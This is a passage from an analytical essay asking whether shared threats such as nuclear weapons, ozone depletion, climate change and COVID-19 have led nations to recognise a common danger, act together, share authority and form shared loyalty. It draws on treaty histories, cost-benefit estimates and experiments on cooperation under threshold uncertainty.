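These estimates are by Kristensen and colleagues. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) adds that the number of nuclear weapons available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. The total still falls slightly each year because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons faster than the nine nuclear-armed countries are adding new ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the total to start rising. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, that France has ordered an increase, and that American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's build-up as the reason. It also notes that India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025 and that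 both took care to avoid escalation.

Judged by the four steps, the superpowers recognised the shared danger from 1962 onwards and took joint action that required sacrifices in the late 1980s and 1990s. Inspections under a few treaties gave them a narrow and temporary form of shared authority. They never reached shared loyalty, and by 2026 they had gone back to doing little more than recognising the danger.

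Most governments have meanwhile tried to address the danger without the nuclear-armed states. In 2017 a large majority of UN members adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons. It came into force in 2021, and 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, nor are the allies that rely on American weapons for protection, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO.

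Members of the nuclear ban treaty closed their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration calling nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state" and rejecting deterrence as a fallacy (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Cousins would have been glad to sign it. But nearly all of these countries had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining changed little for them, and few of them border a nuclear-armed rival. Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack, and its people have more reason than any other to fear nuclear weapons. It has stayed out of the treaty because its government sees threats from China, North Korea and Russia and wants the protection of American nuclear weapons.

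## The ozone treaty

In September 1987, while American and Soviet negotiators were finishing the missile treaty, diplomats from more than sixty countries met in Montreal to discuss the ozone layer. This thin band of gas, 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, and industrial chemicals were destroying it. No enemy was behind the danger, and no government could aim the damage at a rival. The talks produced the Montreal Protocol, which every state has since joined. That outcome is hard to reconcile with Fagley's view that people unite only against a particular enemy.

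### From spray cans to the Antarctic hole

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the main cause of the damage. Manufacturers liked them because they neither burn nor poison people, and used them first in refrigerators, then in air conditioners and, most of all, in aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, pointed out that CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

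Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier, and by one estimate, losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that Americans then cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. These cuts made a real difference because the United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use.

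Europeans were much less worried about the ozone layer than Americans were. The British government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers, whose exports earned the country foreign currency. The United States had already banned CFC aerosols, and in 1983 it proposed a worldwide ban, which the Europeans refused. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed its members to research and to sharing information, but set no limits on CFCs.

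Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. By 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. American officials also cited a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly if chlorine passed a certain level, but European leaders called this scaremongering.

Sunstein thinks the discovery of the ozone hole transformed the negotiations. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators had set the hole aside because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. Both accounts could be right, since ministers and voters at home could worry about the hole even if delegates did not base their arguments on it.

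The Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998 and a freeze from 1992 on the main halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. In London in 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

### What each state gained by joining

A handful of companies in rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to persuade. DuPont, the largest, had fought regulation for a decade. One of its executives told a Senate panel in the 1970s that the case against CFCs was "purely speculative". But in 1986 the company backed an international freeze, and it later promised to stop making CFCs.

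Sunstein finds the reasons for the change unclear, but he suggests several. CFCs were not especially profitable, and they were becoming an embarrassment. American firms had been looking for substitutes since the aerosol ban and probably expected to outsell their foreign competitors. A treaty would create a world market for the substitutes and stop rivals from moving CFC production to countries that had not joined. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret. Imperial Chemical Industries changed its position in a similar way a few years later, and British policy changed with it.

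The Reagan administration disliked costly regulation, and the White House budget office argued against strict controls. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached the same conclusion. Sunstein reports its estimates for the United States, in 1985 dollars, along with forecasts of how much ozone the world would lose:

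| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had done anything. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage, because the growing use of CFCs elsewhere, especially in developing countries, would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if the United States had done nothing. A treaty cost the United States no more than acting alone and brought more than twice the benefit.

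These numbers should be treated with some caution because the EPA wanted a treaty. Its total also depends on predicting more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 and on giving considerable weight to people not yet born. Sunstein argues that the perception mattered more than the exact figures, since no systematic analysis at the time found that the treaty would harm American interests.

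Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, questions how far cost-benefit analysis explains American policy, and a guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) disputes Sunstein's history. Sunstein's own evidence partly supports them. American negotiators were already asking for the near-elimination of CFCs before the study ended the dispute in Washington, and the Senate backed them by 80 votes to 2. The study probably stopped the administration from retreating, but it did not create the policy.

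The treaty also gave reluctant states reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to them and refuse some of their products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more each time another country joined. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this overcame the usual temptation to let others bear the cost, because once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too.

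Trade limits alone would have been a harsh way to bring in poor countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither India nor China signed it. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* explains that an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

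Even the fund depended partly on commercial interest. The administration of George H. W. Bush at first refused to contribute new money because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It agreed to contribute shortly before the London meeting, under pressure from allies, Congress and American companies that hoped to sell the substitutes.

### Cuts, recovery and cheating

Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The fall is slow because some CFCs last for a century.

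The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), one of the bodies behind these assessments, already includes its executive summary.

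The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because strong winds around Antarctica kept the air unusually cold. NOAA (2026) estimates that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their peak.

A legal exemption may do more to slow the recovery. The treaty does not cover ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because the negotiators expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape and thought such uses would decline. Those uses instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann et al. (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and calculated that it could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. MIT dates that recovery to 2073 at the present rate of leakage and 2066 at the rate the negotiators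 assumed. Both dates are based on the chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere, and they are later than 2040 because ozone there should recover before those are gone.

The most serious known case of cheating involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. Annual emissions were roughly 13,000 tonnes higher than before, and the measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

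In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the emissions. They found that at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the surge.

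Scientists detected the hidden CFC production in China without entering a factory, because the gas crosses borders. They did not have to detect it immediately, because a hidden CFC plant gives its owner cheap foam but no power over anyone else. The Joint Chiefs, by contrast, had warned in 1946 that 99 per cent compliance was not enough for atomic bombs. The Chinese government had little reason to protect the producers once they became an embarrassment.

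Detection depends on instruments that need funding. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

In 1995 Russia, whose economy was collapsing, announced that it could not meet its treaty deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the banned substances over its objection, and donors then paid to close its CFC factories. Russia accepted the arrangement, which gave it money to meet a commitment it had already made.

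In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which uses the treaty to limit global warming. It covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Rich countries began cutting them in 2019, while developing countries start later and can draw on the fund. The amendment provides for limits on trade with countries that stay out. At least 164 parties have ratified it, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. American manufacturers again had substitutes to sell and lobbied for ratification.

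### Fear of cancer or concern for mankind

Someone who shares Cousins's hope could say that the ozone treaty proved him right, because people learned of a danger to everyone, were frightened, and persuaded their governments to act together. People were certainly afraid. EPA Journal (1986) ran a doctor's article headlined "Skin Cancer: The Price for a Depleted Ozone Layer". Surgeons removed skin cancers from Reagan's nose in 1985 and 1987, though nobody has shown that this affected his policy.

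In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the public understood the ozone hole better than climate change because simple images from popular culture, such as a shield with a hole in it, made the risk seem immediate and personal. This is close to Anders's point that people fear only what they can picture. Sunstein agrees that skin cancer was easy to imagine, but adds that giving up spray cans cost consumers very little.

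The polls offer less support for the idea that widespread fear produced the treaty. In May 1989, 51 per cent of Americans said they worried a great deal about damage to the ozone layer, compared with 72 per cent for polluted rivers and lakes. ARK's *Northern Ireland Social Attitudes Survey* (1990) found 48 per cent of people there very concerned and 31 per cent a bit concerned. Both surveys came after the treaty, and Americans came to feel much more personally at risk from environmental problems between 1987 and 1989. Much of the fear that people later said produced the treaty may have come from the negotiations and the news about the ozone hole.

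Fear also doesn't explain which countries joined, or when. Ozone loss causes skin cancer mainly in light-skinned people, so Britons had more to fear than Indians. Yet Britain resisted strict limits until its main producer saw a market for substitutes, and India joined after the rich countries agreed to pay. Fear mattered most in the United States in the 1970s, when it changed what people bought and helped bring about the aerosol ban. The ban gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes and the US government a reason to want other countries under the same rules. When it weighed the treaty, the government counted only American deaths.

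Many countries cut their CFC use sooner and further than the protocol required, which is some evidence of a wider concern. Sunstein allows that they may have wanted to show their own citizens and other governments that they were behaving responsibly. But cheap substitutes would also have led to early cuts.

Of the four steps, the ozone treaty reached shared recognition and joint action. It also has a narrow form of shared authority, because a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already controls, even for members that vote against. The treaty did not need shared loyalty, and there is little sign that any formed.

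In practice the members have made these decisions by consensus, so there is little evidence of how a large state would behave after losing a vote that mattered to it. Cooperation has, however, continued as public fear has declined. By 1997 the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the ozone layer had fallen to 40 per cent, yet in 2016 their government helped to negotiate the Kigali Amendment. Sallust would have expected cooperation to weaken as people grew less afraid. It most likely continued because by then leaving the treaty would have been worse for a country than staying.

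## Climate negotiations

The diplomats who wrote the first climate treaty took the ozone agreements as their model. They wanted a framework convention first, like the 1985 Vienna Convention, and binding limits in a later protocol. The comparison was reasonable because carbon dioxide, like CFCs, spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Warming is also a shared danger that doesn't come from an enemy. But carbon dioxide, unlike CFCs, comes from nearly everything people burn, and in 1992 nobody had a cheap substitute to sell.

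### From Rio to Paris

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, its purpose is to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system. The members left "dangerous" undefined and accepted no binding limits on emissions, though they agreed that rich countries should take the lead. They have never agreed on a voting rule, so they have decided almost everything by consensus, which a few determined governments can block.

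In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries accepted no limits. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty on such terms, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew. Sunstein cites estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, whereas his figures for the ozone treaty put American benefits at about 170 times the costs. Most later estimates of climate damage are higher, but estimates like those for Kyoto were common when Bush rejected it.

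At Copenhagen in 2009, leaders agreed that warming should stay below 2 °C, but each country chose its own pledge, and the pledges were far too small to meet the goal. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made this arrangement permanent. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5 °C. They must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but each decides how much to promise and has no legal duty to achieve it. Almost every government joined, largely because the agreement required so little of them.

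The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later under President Joe Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), its separate exit from the 1992 convention, under which the agreement was adopted, is not due until 2027.

### The position at the end of 2026

Every year the UN Environment Programme compares what governments have pledged with what their goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the figures from the October 2026 edition, with all cuts measured from 2025 levels:

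| Cut in global emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to bring warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |
| Pledged, if every country keeps its promise | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even the path in the first row lets warming reach 1.7 or 1.8 °C before it falls. The UN Environment Programme has concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C, and now measures the emissions gap against the smallest overshoot it considers possible. Present pledges would lead to 2.6 °C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Present policies would lead to 2.8 °C, according to the UN text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases, about the same as the year before. They grew by 1.7 per cent a year between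 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016.

The latest UN climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact" to sum up the main political commitments. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and many developing countries complained that it offered too little money. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels". It adds that many developing countries would have accepted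 the pact despite its faults. That may be true, but the vulnerable countries that objected had their own reasons.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, the conference did agree on 36 agenda items, including the future of a fund that helps poor countries adapt. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries adopted a target of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035. But the members failed to agree even on how the convention should make decisions, and postponed the question to the next conference.

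### Why a recognised danger was not enough

Economists usually explain the shortfall in emissions cuts by free riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small share of the benefit, so it prefers to let others do the cutting. This explanation does not account for fear of catastrophe. If warming beyond a certain point would bring sudden and very large harm, a country that helps push the world past that point also brings that harm on itself. Supporters of the 2 °C goal hoped that fear of crossing such a threshold would make every country cut its emissions.

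In 2008 Manfred Milinski, a German biologist, and his colleagues tested whether people would cooperate to avoid a shared loss. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held less than €120 at the end, every player risked losing whatever they had kept. When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, five groups out of ten reached the target. When it was 50 per cent, one group did, and when it was 10 per cent, none did.

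A purely selfish player had no financial reason to pay at the lower risks. Paying a fair share of €20 left a player with €20, while paying nothing left an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk. The two choices were equal at a 50 per cent risk, and paying nothing was better at 10 per cent. Groups cooperated more when the risk was higher, but half of them failed even when failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing everything.

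Scott Barrett, whose account of the ozone treaty stressed its trade restrictions, thought a different kind of uncertainty mattered more. To see why, suppose ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units to avoid a catastrophe. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 1, and each country loses 50 if the total falls short. If nine countries have cut 90 units between them, the tenth will pay 10 to avoid losing 50. Cutting the full 100 units is therefore stable, because no country gains by cheating. Cutting nothing is also stable, because a country acting alone would have to pay 100 to avoid losing 50. The countries only have to convince one another that they will all choose the better outcome, and negotiation is well suited to that.

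Now suppose that the threshold may lie anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every point equally likely. Within this range, each additional unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That saves its supplier an expected 50/100 = 0.5 but costs 1, so no country gains by supplying it alone. The ten countries together would gain 5 from it, so they would do best to supply all 150 units, at a cost of 15 each, and remove the risk. But a country that broke this agreement and supplied nothing would save 15 and raise the risk by only 15 percentage points, an expected loss to itself of 7.5. The loss of 50 and the average threshold of 100 are the same as before, so the uncertainty alone makes cooperation collapse.

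In general, full supply is stable only if each country's loss is at least the cost of a unit multiplied by the width of the uncertain range. With a loss of 50 and a cost of 1 per unit, full supply can be stable if the range is 50 units wide, but not if it is 100. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If each country might lose anything from 0 to 100, the average loss is still 50 and the condition is the same, at least for countries that care only about averages.

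Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. In groups of ten, each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost about €15. Players first announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy. The instructions did not mention climate change.

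| What the players knew | Average pledged by group | Average bought by group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but contributed only about half of what they pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures was caused by one player who broke a pledge. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had known the threshold also gave more weight to trust and fairness. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to each player seeing that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. The players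 trusted one another because of these incentives, although they were anonymous strangers who would never meet again. Barrett wrote of such cases in a theoretical paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), that "nature herself enforces an agreement".

The average loss at stake was the same in all four versions, so the players had equally good reason to be afraid. The versions differed in whether players could tell how much would be enough to prevent the loss. This is a problem for Cousins, who expected a large enough fear to create a world community by itself.

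A second experiment showed how precisely players need to know the tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should break down once the uncertain range was wider than about 16 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

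Unlike players who decide only once, countries can also watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore used Milinski's ten-round game, with 240 people in groups of six at an Australian university. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe on average. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 per cent chance, much better than the near-certain failure in Magdeburg. Groups that got a surprise warning halfway through, narrowing the range to $108–$132, had a 61 per cent chance, although with so few groups the improvement could be luck. A vaguer warning did not help.

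The groups that received the precise warning could have avoided the danger if each player had contributed about $2 more. Only two groups in ten made themselves safe, and most aimed for the middle of the range. Even well-informed people with their own money at risk accepted roughly a 40 per cent chance of disaster to save about $2 each.

The real climate resembles the version with the wide range. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not where they are, and that scientists have not established 2 °C as one of them. By one estimate, the large polar ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the concentration is now above 420. Governments have also behaved much like the students, pledging less than their goals require and adopting policies that fall short of their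 pledges.

Every player in these games was better off if the group succeeded, whereas Saudi Arabia and Russia earn much of their income from fuels that the world would have to stop burning. Even a precisely known threshold might not persuade them to cooperate. The students also faced fixed prices, while the price of clean energy has fallen a great deal. In the example with ten countries, if a unit cost 0.4 instead of 1, full supply would be stable even with the wide range. The UN Environment Programme notes that, since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Falling costs probably explain much of the slower growth in emissions, and governments can welcome cheap electricity even if they don't fear climate change.

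### Beck's communities of risk

Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist, thought that global dangers were changing people's loyalties whatever their governments did. He argued in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) that such dangers create "risk communities" that do not depend on common descent or living in the same place. Other theorists, such as David Held, have called people whose futures depend on one another a community of fate. Beck called the pressure that joins such people "compulsory cosmopolitanism". Nobody can opt out of a changing climate, and television shows people distant victims, so strangers have to deal with one another.

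In the lecture *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society*, Beck (2012) drew on the historian Benedict Anderson's account of nations as "imagined communities". Anderson argued that people who never meet can come to feel they belong together because they know they are living through the same events. Beck thought the expectation of a climate disaster might create this feeling across borders, as newspapers and novels had within nations.

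This is close to Herz's universalism, and Beck's version has the advantage of not requiring people to stop pursuing their own interests. He expected states to cooperate because none could protect itself alone. But he conceded that power, inequality and a sense of injustice shape these new communities, that people may respond to global risk with denial or apathy, and that national feeling was growing stronger in many places. These exceptions make it hard to say what evidence would count against him. *Cosmopolitan communities of climate risk* (Beck, Blok and colleagues, 2013) later offered the idea as an agenda for research.

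The Alliance of Small Island States is probably the best real example of a shared threat uniting countries. Its 39 members, in the Caribbean, the Pacific, the Indian Ocean and elsewhere, have different languages, religions and colonial histories, but they all face rising seas. They have negotiated as a bloc for more than thirty years and did much to get the 1.5 °C limit into the Paris Agreement. But Fagley would have noticed that the islands also have identifiable opponents in the large emitters. The members also don't have to give up much for each other, since together they produce less than 1 per cent of the world's emissions.

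### What people say they would pay

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues, is the largest test of public willingness to contribute. It draws on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would do the same. Those who thought more of their compatriots would give were also more willing to give.

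Andre and colleagues conclude that many people hold back because they underestimate how willing others are to contribute, and that correcting this mistake could help. In a separate experiment, Americans who learned how widely others supported climate action gave somewhat more to a climate charity. Willingness to contribute was also higher in hot and poor countries than in cool and rich ones. This fits the idea that exposure to danger makes people more willing to contribute, although 1 percent of income is also a smaller sum in a poor country.

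The survey covered only what people expect of their compatriots, but what they expect of foreigners matters more for a world community. Someone may trust fellow Kenyans or Norwegians to pay and still assume that China or America will cheat. The question also didn't specify who would collect the money or where it would go. People might agree to pay for flood defences at home but not abroad.

Votes are a harder test of public support for climate action than polls. In June 2021 the Swiss, who are rich and well informed about their melting glaciers, voted on a law that would have raised the cost of petrol and taxed air tickets. Nearly 52 per cent rejected it. Two years later they approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, relied on subsidies and imposed no new taxes.

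Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), studied what moves people between these two answers. They surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them short videos. Most people already recognised the danger of warming, and a video about the damage it would do barely changed support for climate policies. Videos explaining how the policies worked and who would gain from them raised support. People supported measures that they thought would reduce emissions without hurting the poor or their own household.

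### Who should pay for the past

Warming has also given governments something new to quarrel about. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends on the total amount people have emitted since the industrial revolution. A limit on warming therefore fixes how much more people can emit, and whatever one country emits leaves less for the others. When governments take the danger more seriously, they want a lower limit, which leaves them less to divide.

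The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, more than any other country. China now emits more each year than the United States and the European Union combined. India's emissions are large in total but less than half the world average per person. So each government can choose the measure that puts the burden on somebody else. In 1991 the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain accused Western researchers of "environmental colonialism" for counting methane from poor farmers' rice fields alongside exhaust from rich people's cars. During the Kyoto talks, Brazil proposed that rich countries cut emissions in proportion to how much each had warmed the planet, but the other governments did not adopt the formula.

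Much of the argument since then has been about money. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, but at Baku in 2024 rich countries agreed only to lead in raising $300 billion a year for them by 2035. An Indian delegate called the sum an "optical illusion". At Antalya developing countries complained again about finance and about the European Union's new charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar trade measures because the ozone treaty used them. But members of the ozone treaty agreed on its trade rules together and paid poor countries to comply. Many of Europe's trading partners regard the carbon charge as a penalty that a rich bloc has imposed on them.

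Of the four steps, climate diplomacy has achieved shared recognition and some joint action, though far less action than governments say they need. It has not produced shared authority or shared loyalty. Even the recognition is insecure, since Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". Two months earlier, the International Court of Justice had advised unanimously, in a non-binding opinion, that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may owe reparations if they breach it. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the campaign for the opinion. No large emitter has offered to pay reparations.

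## Cooperation during and after COVID-19

Governments have argued about climate change for more than thirty years, but they had only weeks to react to COVID-19. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the first cases in December 2019. By 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic, the virus had reached more than a hundred countries, and it went on to kill people in nearly all of them. Well over two years later, the death toll was up to 18 million, according to *Social and moral psychology of COVID-19 across 69 countries*.

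In March 2020, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments that "our world faces a common enemy". The virus threatened every nation at once, but it had no intentions, and no government stood to gain from its spread. People should have drawn together across borders if Cousins was right, or looked for a human opponent to blame if Fagley was.

### The genome, the trials and the vaccine pool

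Scientists cooperated before their governments did. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the virus's genome by 5 January 2020. The Chinese government had told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission, but on 11 January Zhang let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, post the sequence on a public website. Officials closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification", and the government then shared its own sequences with the WHO. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design on 13 January and injected its first volunteer nine weeks later.

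In March 2020 the WHO launched Solidarity, a trial in which hospitals in many countries tested the same drugs under the same rules. By October, 405 hospitals in 30 countries had enrolled more than 11,000 patients. The results showed that four promising treatments, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, did little or nothing to prevent deaths. A single country would have needed much longer to learn this.

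The most ambitious joint project was COVAX, a pooled scheme for buying vaccines. The WHO ran it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which pays for developing new ones. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so a country that ordered only one might back a failure. Ordering many through a pool would insure all its members against that risk. Richer members would pay for their own doses, donors would pay for 92 poorer countries, and COVAX would share the supply by population until every country could protect a fifth of its people. About 190 countries took part, and the goal was two billion doses by the end of 2021, according to *A new definition for global bioethics*. China joined in October 2020. The Trump administration refused because of the WHO's role, and the United States joined only after Joe Biden took office in January 2021.

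### Masks and vaccines

At the start of the pandemic, governments competed for medical supplies. In early March 2020, France requisitioned masks and Germany banned their export. Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe, asked its European Union partners for help and at first got none. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports, mostly of medical goods.

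The European Union recovered from this bad start. German hospitals took in Italian patients, and in July the member states agreed to borrow €750 billion together, with Italy and Spain as the largest beneficiaries, over the objections of several thriftier governments. The countries that made this sacrifice for foreigners had shared a parliament, a court and a market for decades. This fits Coser's view that an outside threat strengthens a group whose members already value it.

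Outside Europe, there was less existing cooperation to build on. By late 2020, high-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved more than half of the expected vaccine doses. They had realised that ordering several vaccines themselves would give them the same protection COVAX offered if one failed. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its people several times over. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* attributes COVAX's shortfall mainly to these private deals, which had committed manufacturers' early output to other buyers.

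India caused the other large shortfall. The Serum Institute of India, which was to be COVAX's main supplier, made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as a terrible wave of infections began at home, the Indian government halted most exports, and it let supplies to COVAX resume only in November. Gavi's *Report to the Board* (2021) still listed the Indian restrictions among the things that could upset its forecasts. *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* and *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* give figures for the early months, which can be set beside those for the whole year:

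| | Doses expected through COVAX | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, by the end of March 2021 | up to 100 million | 38 million |
| Africa, January to June 2021 | 66 million | 18.2 million |
| All countries, by the end of 2021 | 2 billion | 900–957 million |

*Despite late-year push, Covax falls 1 billion vaccines short of 2021 goal*, in The Hill, gives the lower figure for the year and reports that a third of the doses went out in December. About a fifth of COVAX's doses were for high-income countries that had paid into the pool.

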